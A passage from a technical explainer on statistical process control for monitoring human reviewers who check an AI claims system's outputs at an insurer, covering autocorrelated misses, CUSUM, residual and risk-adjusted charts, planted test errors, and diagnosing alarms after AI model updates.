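A second miss in a row adds only about half as much evidence of a change in review quality as the first, because misses tend to cluster even when quality hasn't changed.

In the simulations with r at 0.20, each chart was set to give a false alarm about once every 17,000 observations, and the defect rate was then raised from 1%. The table shows how many observations each chart needed to detect the rise.

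| Rate rises to | p-chart | Ordinary CUSUM with wider limit | CUSUM from the two-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,352 | 626 | 510 |
| 5% | 272 | 184 | 155 |
| 20% | 77 | 35 | 33 |
| 50% | 59 | 13 | 18 |
| 90% | 54 | 7 | 28 |

The new CUSUM detects small and moderate rises sooner. It is slower when the rate jumps to 50% or more, because most misses then follow another miss and add very little to the sum. With these settings, the first miss in a run adds 0.916 and the second adds 0.056. If a reviewer suddenly started to approve everything, the run of misses would at first count as ordinary clustering.

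The advantage also depends on how rare misses are. At the insurer's normal miss rate of 20%, a second miss is still fairly informative, and by the same approximations both CUSUMs take about 55 planted errors to detect a rise to 40%. An organisation that charts planted errors can therefore just widen the limit. The new CUSUM is more useful for audited approvals, where misses are rare, if the organisation knows r well. Mousavi and Reynolds assume that r comes from a large baseline and stays the same when the miss rate rises, but fatigue might well increase both r and the miss rate.

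Widening the limit can lead the insurer to accept preventable misses as normal, a drawback that simulations don't show. If misses cluster because reviewers are exhausted on Friday afternoons, for example, the insurer could shorten the shift instead.

### Weekly totals

Another option is to plot weekly totals of the results. Only the last few results of one week are close to the first few of the next, so short clusters create little correlation between the totals. With 20 planted errors a week and r = 0.2, the two-state model gives a correlation of about 0.01 between neighbouring weeks.

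The totals still vary more than they would if the results were independent. The usual p-chart formula puts the insurer's limit at 47%, but when r is 0.2 the limit should be about 52%, so an alarm takes 11 misses instead of 10. The insurer can instead set the limit from the spread of its weekly totals in the baseline period.

Weekly totals work particularly well when the miss rate follows a regular daily pattern. If half the planted errors fall in the morning and half in the afternoon, every week contains the same mixture of alert and tired reviewing. The totals then vary slightly less than they would if the miss rate were 20% all day.

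Weekly totals take longer to reveal a change. In the simulations by Mousavi and Reynolds, the p-chart took more than twice as long as either CUSUM to detect a rise to 2.5%. Part of the delay comes from waiting for each block to finish, which is easy to avoid. With r at 0.05 and a jump to 50%, the p-chart needed 57 observations if it waited for the end of the block, but only 10 if it signaled at the fifth defect. If the insurer's alarm level is 11 misses and the team reaches it on Wednesday, the insurer has no reason to wait until Friday. Weekly totals also do little about causes that last longer than a week, such as a month of overload.

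### Spacing planted cases apart

The organisation can reduce the effect of correlation by spacing out planted cases, because it decides when each test happens. Most industrial processes lack this remedy. If correlation fades after two or three cases, the insurer only has to keep planted errors further apart than that, and it already does by planting one for every 50 genuine outputs. Even if successive reviews had a correlation of 0.5, results 50 cases apart would be almost uncorrelated under the two-state model. Spacing should also prevent one planted error from influencing the reviewer's decision on the next.

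Spacing reviews out within a day does not remove the correlation between them when something affects the whole day. Suppose the team misses 40% of errors on one day in five, perhaps because of a backlog, and 15% on the other days. The average miss rate is 20%, and any two results from the same day have a correlation of about 0.06, whether they are five minutes or five hours apart.

More tests on the same days then add less than they seem to. If results within a day share a correlation ρ and the day contains m planted errors, the variance factor is:

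1 + (m − 1) × ρ

| Planted errors a day | Planted errors a week | Variance factor | Equivalent independent results a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.19 | 17 |
| 20 | 100 | 2.19 | 46 |

Planting five times as many errors gives less than three times as much information. However many errors the insurer plants in a single day, it can't get the equivalent of more than 16 independent results, so it should spread them over as many days as possible.

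Spacing helps even less when a problem affects one reviewer for months, because all of that reviewer's results share the same cause. A separate chart for each reviewer works better, although collecting enough results takes longer. If the same AI fault affects the whole team for a month, neither spacing nor separate charts will make the results independent. The insurer then needs to plant a variety of errors, so that the results do not all depend on one fault.

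### How a forecast can absorb a decline

To make a residual chart, the organisation fits a model that predicts each result from the previous one, then plots the residuals, which are the differences between the actual results and the predictions. If the model is right, the residuals are uncorrelated, so standard chart limits apply.

For a series with mean μ and correlation r between neighbouring points, the forecast is:

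forecast = μ + r × (previous result − μ)

The problem arises when the mean rises by an amount d and stays there. The first forecast after the rise uses a result from before it, so the residual contains the full d. Each later forecast uses a result that includes the rise, so the forecast goes up by r × d and only (1 − r) × d remains in the residual.

Suppose the insurer's weekly miss rates have a correlation of 0.5 and the true rate rises from 20% to 40%. The table shows what happens if the results follow the true rate exactly.

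| Week | Miss rate | Forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| First week | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Second week | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Third week | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

With a correlation of 0.8, the residual would be only 4 points from the second week onwards. If the first week doesn't trigger an alarm, the chart has to detect a doubling of the miss rate from a much smaller signal. Chin and Apley (2008) call this effect "forecast recovery" in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*.

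Residuals also vary less than the original results, which offsets part of the loss. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, shows that after the first point, the shift measured in standard deviations is multiplied by √((1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)). This factor is 0.58 when r is 0.5 and 0.23 when r is 0.9. When the correlation is negative, the factor is above 1, so residuals make a lasting shift easier to see.

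An organisation can make the problem worse by fitting the model to a period in which reviewers' performance was already declining. Suppose reviewers received 20 planted errors a week, and their miss rate rose steadily from 10% to 30% over the baseline period. Results from neighbouring weeks would have a correlation of about 0.3, even if each week's result depended only on that week's miss rate. A model fitted to those data would treat part of the decline as normal and predict it.

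### Observations or residuals?

Statisticians disagree about whether to chart the observations with adjusted limits or the residuals. Wieringa compared the two using Shewhart charts. With positive correlation, the chart of observations generally detected a lasting shift sooner, unless r was extremely close to 1, when the first residual after the shift is usually large enough to trigger an alarm. With negative correlation, the residual chart was better. Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, also notes that residual charts sometimes detect shifts less well than charts of the observations, and that they require building a model first. Zhang's alternative is an EWMA chart of the observations, with limits that allow for the correlation.

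Chin and Apley hold the opposite view, that residual charts generally perform better and are easier to design. Their survey covers more advanced charts, some of which look for the distinctive pattern that a shift leaves in the residuals. But it also warns that errors in the fitted model can badly affect these charts, and its simulations show how much forecast recovery can cost. An EWMA of residuals, tuned for the purpose, took 28 points to detect a small lasting shift in independent data. With a correlation of 0.9, it took 354, when false alarms came every 500 points. (The correlated series also varied more, which would make the shift harder to detect with any chart.)

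The size of the shift explains some of the disagreement. According to *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, an EWMA of the observations still detects shifts well when data are correlated, but charts designed for correlated data are usually better for shifts of more than two standard deviations. A large shift often triggers an alarm at the first point, before the forecast has adjusted.

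How a decline begins also matters. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* (2002) points out that in many industrial processes, inertia carries a disturbance forward just as it does ordinary variation, but many common models treat the disturbance differently. Suppose an overload adds 10 points to the miss rate every week, and half of any excess carries over to the next week. The miss rate rises by 10 points, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches a rise of 20. The forecast accounts for the half that carries over, so the residual stays at 10 points every week, the full size of the new disturbance.

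A reviewer's miss rate may rise at once when an unfamiliar type of AI error appears, or gradually as a backlog grows from week to week. Since an organisation rarely knows in advance which to expect, the chart of observations with adjusted limits is the safer main chart for lasting declines. A residual chart can run beside it to detect sudden jumps. Wieringa also proposes a compromise in which the forecast uses an EWMA to follow changes in the mean, so that more of the shift stays in the residuals. This chart outperformed the other two when correlation was positive, but its limits still needed some adjustment by trial and error.

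Most of this research concerns continuous measurements, such as the dimensions of a part. A weekly miss rate is a reasonable approximation of a continuous measurement if it includes enough cases. Individual results are yes-or-no, so the CUSUM based on the two-state model suits them better than a residual chart.

### Checking the baseline for correlation

Ignoring correlation is an old and common mistake. Alwan and Roberts, cited by Mousavi and Reynolds, summarised more than 200 quality control applications in which the data violated the charts' assumptions. Even Shewhart ignored correlation in an example from his 1931 book. He grouped 204 measurements of electrical insulation into 51 averages, eight of which fell outside his limits. Wieringa reanalysed the measurements with charts that allow for correlation and reached different conclusions.

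The insurer should first plot its baseline results in time order. If the miss rate drifts upwards, the insurer needs to explain the drift before estimating r, because drift alone produces correlation.

If the miss rate looks stable, r is easy to estimate by counting pairs of neighbouring results, as Fatemi Ghomi and Sogandi (2018) explain in *A two-sided Bernoulli-based CUSUM control chart with autocorrelated observations*. Suppose the baseline contains 401 planted errors, which make 400 pairs.

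| Previous result | Pairs | Followed by a miss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 320 | 54 | 16.9% |
| Missed | 80 | 26 | 32.5% |

The estimate of r is the difference between the two shares, or about 0.16. If the results were independent, chance would typically move the estimate by about 0.05 in either direction, so 0.16 is good evidence of clustering. With only 100 pairs, chance would typically move the estimate by 0.10, and 0.16 would be weak evidence. At 20 planted errors a week, the insurer needs about 20 weeks to collect 401 results.

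The order of the results determines which kind of clustering the estimate can reveal. Pairing each result with the same reviewer's previous one is best for finding fatigue and lapses of attention. Pairing it with the team's previous result, whoever reviewed it, is better for finding causes that affect everyone, such as a difficult batch.

Differences between reviewers can look like clustering. If half the reviewers miss 10% of errors and the other half miss 30%, pairs of results from the same reviewer show a correlation of about 0.06, even if no reviewer's misses cluster. Chen and colleagues faced this problem because some judges granted asylum far more often than others. Subtracting each reviewer's own average removes the false correlation but introduces a small negative one, roughly −1 divided by the number of results per reviewer. With 20 results each, independent results would give an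 estimate of about −0.05. Chen and colleagues avoided this bias by leaving the decision under examination out of the average.

Comparing only neighbouring reviews can overlook longer clusters, so the insurer should also compare pairs of reviews from the same day with pairs from different days. If results from opposite ends of a day are as strongly correlated as neighbouring results, something is affecting the whole day. The insurer can also check how much the weekly number of misses varies. With 20 independent planted errors a week and a miss rate of 20%, its variance should be about 3.2. A variance of 6 or more over 20 weeks would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

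The remedy should depend on how long these checks show the correlation lasting. If it disappears within a few cases, the planted errors are already far enough apart to avoid it. If it lasts a day, the insurer should spread the tests over more days and set its limits from the actual spread of weekly totals. If it lasts for weeks, it may reflect a real decline in review quality during the baseline period rather than noise, since the two look much the same.

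## When the cases sent to reviewers change

A control chart can also raise an alarm because the work has changed. If an AI system starts to make errors that are harder to spot, reviewers will miss more of them even if they are just as careful as before. This rise will last, unlike a cluster of misses on an afternoon when reviewers are tired. The methods for telling it apart from a real decline in reviewers' performance come mostly from heart surgery, where some surgeons operate on much sicker patients than others, and from the monitoring of medical AI models. Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on people who review AI outputs, so the insurer's figures in this section are calculations.

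### How a review stream shifts

An update to the AI system may remove one kind of error and introduce another. If a vendor runs the model, the insurer may not know about the update. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

A new threshold for automatic approval changes which outputs reach a person. Suppose the insurer stops reviewing the 500 outputs about which the model is most confident, and these contain 5 of the week's 40 errors. Reviewers now receive 500 outputs with 35 errors, so the AI error rate in their stream rises from 4% to 7%, and the remaining claims are probably the difficult ones. (If the experiments on rare targets carry over, more frequent errors may also make reviewers readier to intervene.)

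The mix of cases sent to reviewers can change even if the threshold stays the same. Guan and colleagues describe models that predict kidney injury. Over nine years, the models ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. If the insurer's model drifted in the same way, a fixed cut-off of 95% confidence would gradually let a different set of claims through.

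New customers bring new kinds of claims. An insurer that starts to cover farms will receive claims for livestock and machinery that neither the model nor the handlers know well. Claims also change with the seasons, from burst pipes in January to hail in summer, so a baseline from a quiet spring is a poor guide to the winter. Sometimes the right answer changes while the claims stay the same. After a change in policy wording, a payment that would have been correct last month may be wrong today, and the reference answers for old planted cases may be out of date.

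Reassigning staff changes both who reviews and what they review. Replacing a handler who catches 90% of errors with one who catches 70% lowers a five-person team's catch rate by 4 percentage points, though no individual has got worse. Managers also tend to give the hardest cases to their best people. Suppose a senior handler catches 92% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones, while a junior catches 88% and 40%. If hard errors make up 80% of the errors that reach the senior and 10% of those that reach the junior, the senior's overall catch rate is 66% and the junior's is 83%.

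### Easy errors and hard errors

In the earlier example of planted cases, reviewers caught 90% of wrong amounts (easy errors) but only 50% of overlooked exclusions (hard errors). Suppose the insurer's AI system makes only these two kinds of error. At first, 75% of the errors are easy, so the overall catch rate is 80%. Then the vendor adds an arithmetic check that removes most of the wrong amounts, and only 25% of the remaining errors are easy. The table covers the three weeks before the update and the three weeks after.

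| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | All errors caught | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 81 of 90 | 15 of 30 | 96 of 120 | 80% | 24 |
| After the update | 9 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 16 |

The catch rate has fallen by 20 points, although the reviewers work exactly as before. Customers are better off, because 16 wrong payments get through instead of 24. A manager who watched only the catch rate would order retraining, even though the rate fell because the AI system improved.

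An easier mix of cases can hide a real decline in reviewers' performance in the same way. Suppose the update instead removes most of the overlooked exclusions, while the reviewers' odds of missing an error (the share missed divided by the share caught) double. For easy errors, the odds rise from 1/9 to 2/9, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 18%. For hard errors, the odds rise from 1 to 2, so the miss rate rises from 50% to 67%.

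| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | All errors caught | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 81 of 90 | 15 of 30 | 96 of 120 | 80% | 24 |
| After the update and the decline | 74 of 90 | 1 of 4 | 75 of 94 | 80% | 19 |

The team would have missed only about 11 errors if it had kept its earlier standard, even though its catch rate and number of misses both look fine. Override counts can't be used to identify this decline, because they depend on both the AI system's errors and the reviewers' accuracy.

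Both examples describe the AI system's real errors. The same thing happens on a chart of planted errors if the insurer keeps choosing them from the system's latest mistakes, which is a sensible way to keep the test realistic.

### Separate charts for each kind of error

The simplest remedy is stratification, or keeping a separate chart for each kind of error. A change in the mix then changes how many points each chart receives but not its expected miss rate. To get a single figure for a report, the insurer can weight the catch rates by the original mix. In the second example this gives 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 33%, or about 70%, which shows the decline. That figure is unreliable, though, because the estimate for hard errors would be based on four cases.

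The main drawback of stratification is that it leaves few cases for each chart. Suppose 15 of the 20 planted errors each week are easy and 5 are hard. The insurer wants to detect a doubling of the odds of a miss, and sets the limits so that the two charts together give one false alarm every 78 weeks. By the same approximations as for the Bernoulli CUSUM, the chart of easy errors would take about 7 weeks to detect the change on its own, and the chart of hard errors about 10. With six kinds of error and three or four cases a week for each, the charts would be too slow for most purposes.

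### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

A risk-adjusted chart puts all the cases together but scores each one against what was expected for a case of that difficulty. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed one for surgeons. It works like the Bernoulli CUSUM, but the weights vary from case to case. For an error with an expected miss rate p, on a chart that should detect an increase of the odds by a factor R:

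- a miss adds ln[R ÷ (1 − p + R × p)]
- a catch adds ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)], which is negative when R is above 1

Multiplying the odds of a miss by R turns a miss rate of p into R × p ÷ (1 − p + R × p). Dividing this new rate by p shows how much more likely a miss has become, and the weight of a miss is the logarithm of that ratio. The weight of a catch is calculated the same way, using the chance of a catch. Steiner and colleagues define the change in terms of odds because each patient starts from a different risk. The same reasoning applies to errors of different difficulty, since odds can always double, even when doubling the miss rate itself would take it from 60% to above 100%.

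For a doubling of the odds, R is 2 and the insurer's weights are:

| Kind of error | Expected miss rate | Miss rate after a doubling of the odds | Weight of a miss | Weight of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 18% | +0.598 | −0.095 |
| Hard | 50% | 67% | +0.288 | −0.405 |

A missed easy error counts about twice as much against the reviewers as a missed hard one, and a caught hard error counts about four times as much in their favor as a caught easy one. A limit of about 4.1 gives one false alarm every 78 weeks at the original mix, the same rate as the earlier Bernoulli CUSUM with a limit of 5. The table shows how many weeks each chart takes on average to give an alarm if the planted errors follow the mix of real ones. These averages ignore overshoot.

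| Situation | Overall catch rate | Ordinary CUSUM | Risk-adjusted CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80% | 78 | 78 |
| Errors get harder (25% easy), reviewers unchanged | 60% | 1.9 | 53 |
| Odds of a miss double, same mix | 70% | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Odds of a miss double, errors get easier (96% easy) | 80% | 78 | 4.9 |

When errors become harder to catch, the ordinary chart raises a false alarm within two weeks, even though reviewers have not got worse. When an easier mix hides a real decline, the ordinary chart raises an alarm only by chance, while the risk-adjusted chart detects the decline in about five weeks.

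The combined chart is slower to detect a decline when reviewers get worse at only one kind of error. If the odds of a miss doubled for hard errors alone, the combined chart would take about 18 weeks to raise an alarm, because continued good results on easy errors would pull the sum back down. The separate chart of hard errors would take about 10 weeks. An insurer that worries about one kind of error should therefore chart it separately as well as using the combined chart.

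Steiner and colleagues tried their chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. In the baseline period, the estimated risk of dying within 30 days ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest. Unadjusted charts signalled that the trainee surgeons were doing exceptionally well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for patient risk, because the trainees had operated on lower-risk patients and the experienced surgeon on higher-risk ones.

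The trainees' figures had another flaw that a risk score cannot correct. When an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over, and the hospital counted the case as the senior's. An insurer would create the same distortion if junior handlers could pass difficult claims to senior colleagues and the log recorded only the person who made the final decision.

Besides the EWMA, the insurer could show reviewers a running total of observed misses minus expected misses. With 15 easy and 5 hard planted errors, it expects 4 misses a week. With 5 easy and 15 hard ones it expects 8, so a week with 8 misses is normal. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, point out that good runs on such a plot can mask poor ones. One surgeon in their data ended a 14-month period with 2.5 fewer serious complications than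 expected, yet the CUSUM flagged two stretches of deterioration within it. They therefore draw the running difference and colour the stretches that the CUSUM flags. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, conclude from simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better than the plain running difference, which is popular in surgery.

### Where the expected miss rates come from

With two kinds of error, the insurer can estimate the miss rate for each just by counting. If reviewers missed 30 of 300 easy errors and 50 of 100 hard ones during the baseline period, the expected miss rates are 10% and 50%, with 95% intervals of 7% to 14% and 40% to 60%.

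With more features, the usual tool is logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each feature on the logarithm of the odds:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁ × (first feature) + b₂ × (second feature) + …

For the two kinds of error, a is −2.197 and the single feature, which is 1 for a hard error and 0 for an easy one, has a coefficient of 2.197. The odds of missing a hard error are therefore nine times the odds of missing an easy one. The insurer could add the length of the claim file or the size of the wrong payment as features. It could also use separate models for different kinds of case. Cordier and colleagues built one for each of seven surgical specialties, using different operations from the ones they charted.

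These expected rates apply only to cases known to be errors. If the insurer charts audited approvals instead, it needs the expected share of approvals that are wrong, and that share also rises when the AI system makes more mistakes.

Even a correct model needs a lot of data. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, repeatedly drew samples from the same heart surgery records and used each sample to set up a chart that should give a false alarm every 1,000 patients. When the samples contained about 50 deaths, the true interval between false alarms ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients. With four times as many deaths, the typical error was roughly half as large. At four misses a week, the insurer would need about 12 weeks to collect 50 misses and almost a year to collect 200.

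Most of the error in their simulations came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. The insurer should therefore estimate its overall miss rate precisely before it refines the difficulty model. To set the limit cautiously, it can follow their advice and draw many samples from the baseline data, calculate the limit for each, and choose one that keeps false alarms as rare as planned in 95% of the samples.

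### When the difficulty model is wrong

Jones and Steiner assumed that the risk model was correct except for random estimation error. If the model has other errors, more data will not fix them. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (2019) reports that a poorly fitting risk model makes the chart's false alarms less predictable and proposes transforming the risk score to improve the fit.

If a model overstates the difficulty of cases, poor reviewing can look acceptable. Suppose the insurer expects reviewers to miss 20% of wrong amounts when they normally miss 10%. If their odds of a miss then double, the miss rate rises to 18%, which appears on the chart as slightly better than expected.

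If a model understates the difficulty of cases, the AI system's behaviour can look like a failure by the reviewers. After an update, the system might give a fluent explanation with every wrong amount, and even attentive handlers might miss 30% of them. If the model's predicted miss rate were still 10%, the risk-adjusted chart would typically raise an alarm in about two weeks.

Choosing the features needs as much care as fitting the model. Steiner and colleagues note that the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries matters, but the risk score for heart patients leaves it out because the surgeon would have to judge it. A surgeon who rated every case as difficult would always seem to do better than predicted. For the same reason, the insurer shouldn't let handlers rate the difficulty of their own cases.

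The model also should not adjust for the time of day or the length of the queue. Both may well predict misses, but including them would raise the number of misses expected from tired or overloaded reviewers, and the chart would stop detecting fatigue and overload. A sound rule is to use only features of the case that were fixed before the reviewer opened it.

To test the model, the insurer can group new results by expected miss rate and compare expected with actual misses in each group. But if reviewers miss more than expected in one group, the model may be wrong or the reviewers may have become worse at those cases. A match between expected and actual misses in a stable period is therefore more informative about the model than a mismatch after an alarm.

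### Planted cases that go stale

Planted cases allow a comparison without a difficulty model, because the insurer can keep using the same set while everything else changes. If reviewers caught 80% of the set in March and 65% in September, the drop is not due to harder incoming claims.

The set of planted errors becomes less representative as the AI system's errors change. After the update that removed most of the wrong amounts, only 25% of the real errors are easy, compared with 75% of the old planted errors. Reviewers would still catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones. The 80% is the better guide to whether the reviewers have changed, while the 60% better reflects how well they protect customers. The insurer can convert one figure into the other by reweighting the catch rates for each kind of error, but it has no catch rate for kinds missing from the old set.

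The insurer can use the side-by-side comparison suggested earlier to link the old set of errors to a new one. Over ten weeks, it could plant 100 errors from each set, in random order and among the same reviewers. Suppose the reviewers catch 80 of the old errors and 70 of the new ones. Because the same people reviewed both sets on the same days, the gap reflects differences between the cases and chance. The insurer can then enter the new errors on its risk-adjusted chart with an expected miss rate of 30%, so that a 70% catch rate will not trigger an alarm after the old set is retired.

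A hundred errors from each set is hardly enough, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 22 points. With 400 from each, the margin shrinks to about 6 points either way, but planting those 800 errors at 20 a week takes 40 weeks. Uncertainty also accumulates with each replacement of the set. After four replacements, each with a margin of 6 points, a comparison with the first set has a margin of about 12 points.

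Replacing only part of the set at a time limits both problems. If the insurer changes a quarter of the cases every few months, it can use the other three quarters to compare results from one version to the next. It should also hold back some old cases that no reviewer has seen. If reviewers catch 85% of the familiar cases but only 75% of similar unseen ones, they have probably learned the test cases. These suggestions are based on analogy with other kinds of testing, and their value in AI review is untested.

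### Limits that move with the cases

When the mix of cases changes, a fixed limit gives a different rate of false alarms, even on a risk-adjusted chart with a perfect difficulty model. The insurer's chart gives a false alarm every 78 weeks at the original mix, every 53 weeks when most errors are hard, and every 98 weeks when 96% are easy. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) used more than 100,000 scenarios based on the heart surgery data and found that a changing patient mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms. Wittenberg reports fewer false alarms when average risk is higher, the opposite of the insurer's example, so an organisation should calculate the effect for its own mix.

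Alternatively, the limit can change with the cases. Software simulates many series of results for the cases that have arrived, assuming no decline in review quality, and sets each new limit so that false alarms accumulate at a planned rate. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such limits where people's responses to a model alter the data.

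Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, and a doctor gives antibiotics. If the patient stays well, the prediction looks wrong, although the patient might have developed sepsis without treatment. Judging the model only on untreated patients avoids this problem but leaves mostly patients with low predicted risk, and the selection changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

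Feng and colleagues therefore track how often untreated patients at a given predicted risk have the bad outcome. They prove that this method is valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This condition can also take into account other recorded facts about the patient. The second is that the bias from selecting untreated patients stays constant over time. A doctor who acts on an unrecorded impression of a patient could violate both conditions.

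In the main simulations, the chart took longer to raise an alarm when doctors trusted the model more. The model's predictions had become least accurate for the patients at highest risk, and doctors who trusted it more treated more of those patients, which removed them from the data. The chart monitors the model, and accounts for doctors' behaviour only because it distorts the results, so a hospital could not use the chart to find out whether its doctors had become worse at spotting wrong predictions.

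The work is still useful for monitoring reviewers, both for its moving limits and for its warning about the data. If an insurer judges its AI system by complaints about paid claims, the system will seem to have got worse when careless reviewers let more errors through.

### Resetting the baseline after each update

After an update, the old expected miss rates may no longer apply. Resetting the baseline once is harmless if the reviewers are working well at the time, but resetting it after every update can hide a slow decline in their performance, just as recalculating it every quarter can. Steiner and colleagues make the same criticism of surgical charts that continually re-estimate the acceptable death rate.

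Suppose the vendor updates the system every quarter, and the reviewers' odds of missing an error rise by a fifth between one update and the next. For simplicity, suppose also that the errors stay equally hard to spot.

| Baseline | Miss rate | Rise since the previous baseline | Rise since the first baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | | |
| After update 1 | 23% | 3 points | 3 points |
| After update 2 | 26% | 3 points | 6 points |
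| After update 3 | 30% | 4 points | 10 points |
| After update 4 | 34% | 4 points | 14 points |

The insurer plants about 260 errors a quarter, so chance alone would typically change the measured miss rate by three or four percentage points from one quarter to the next. No single quarter's increase would stand out, and a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds would rarely detect a rise of a fifth. After a year, though, the team would miss about 14 of the 40 errors a week instead of 8.

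Comparing the latest baseline with the first is harder in practice, because the errors will have changed too. To make the comparison, the insurer needs planted cases that have stayed in the set throughout. If reviewers still catch as many of those as they did in the first baseline period, the insurer can set new expected rates with some confidence. If they catch fewer, it should find out why before changing the rates.

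Resets also leave gaps in the monitoring. A new baseline of 100 planted errors takes five weeks to collect, so if the vendor updated the system every month, the chart would never start. It is better to keep the expected rates for the kinds of error that the update didn't change and estimate new rates only for those it did. Jones and Steiner accept that a chart with little baseline data may have to keep updating its estimates after monitoring begins, but they warn against using results from periods when performance was already poor.

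### Finding the cause of an alarm

While the insurer rechecks recent approvals after an alarm, it can also look for the cause. It should start with the easiest checks and consider the reviewers as a cause last, because retraining people for a problem they didn't create wastes time and makes them distrust the chart.

Suppose the ordinary CUSUM gives an alarm. Since its sum was last at zero, reviewers have missed 23 of 60 planted errors, when 12 would be normal.

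**Data faults.** The insurer rechecks the reference answers for the 23 misses and checks that the software showed the right files and recorded the decisions correctly. Two of the planted "errors" turn out to be correct payments. Without them the sum would be about 3.9, below the limit of 5, but 21 misses out of 58 is still a lot.

Next, the insurer checks the case mix by counting the easy and hard errors. It finds 28 easy errors and 30 hard ones, so it should have expected 2.8 misses among the easy errors and 15 among the hard ones, or about 18 in total. Chance often produces an excess as large as the remaining 3 misses. On the risk-adjusted chart, the weights of the 58 results add up to slightly less than zero, so the chart shows no sign of a general decline.

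**The AI system.** The insurer then checks whether the climb began around the time of an update, and reruns some stored claims to see whether the system's outputs have changed. Ten of the 30 hard errors come from a new version that misreads a clause on flood damage. Reviewers missed 9 of these 10, compared with 9 of the 20 older ones. If the new errors were no harder than the old ones, reviewers would miss nine or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the insurer was looking for an unusual group.

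The reviewers are probably as good as before at catching the errors they know, but they need to see examples of the new one. The insurer should not simply enter 90% as the expected miss rate for flood claims, because the chart would then show no alarm while nearly all of these wrong payments reached customers.

An update can also make familiar errors more convincing, for example by adding a confident explanation to each proposal. The insurer can test for this by presenting some of its earlier planted errors in the old style and others in the new style, then comparing how often reviewers catch each kind.

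There is strong evidence that reviewers have got worse if they also miss more of the old planted errors, in the old style and within each kind. The insurer can then check whether the extra misses come from one person or from everyone, and whether they follow long stretches without a break. The false override rate helps to show whether reviewers have lost ability or become more inclined to approve.

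Guan and colleagues argue that each kind of shift in a medical AI model needs its own correction, and the same seems true of reviewers. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert examine the failures behind an alarm, because the risk model may have missed something that another surgeon would recognise. They add that someone else on the team may be at fault. At the insurer, that might be the manager who raised the daily target.
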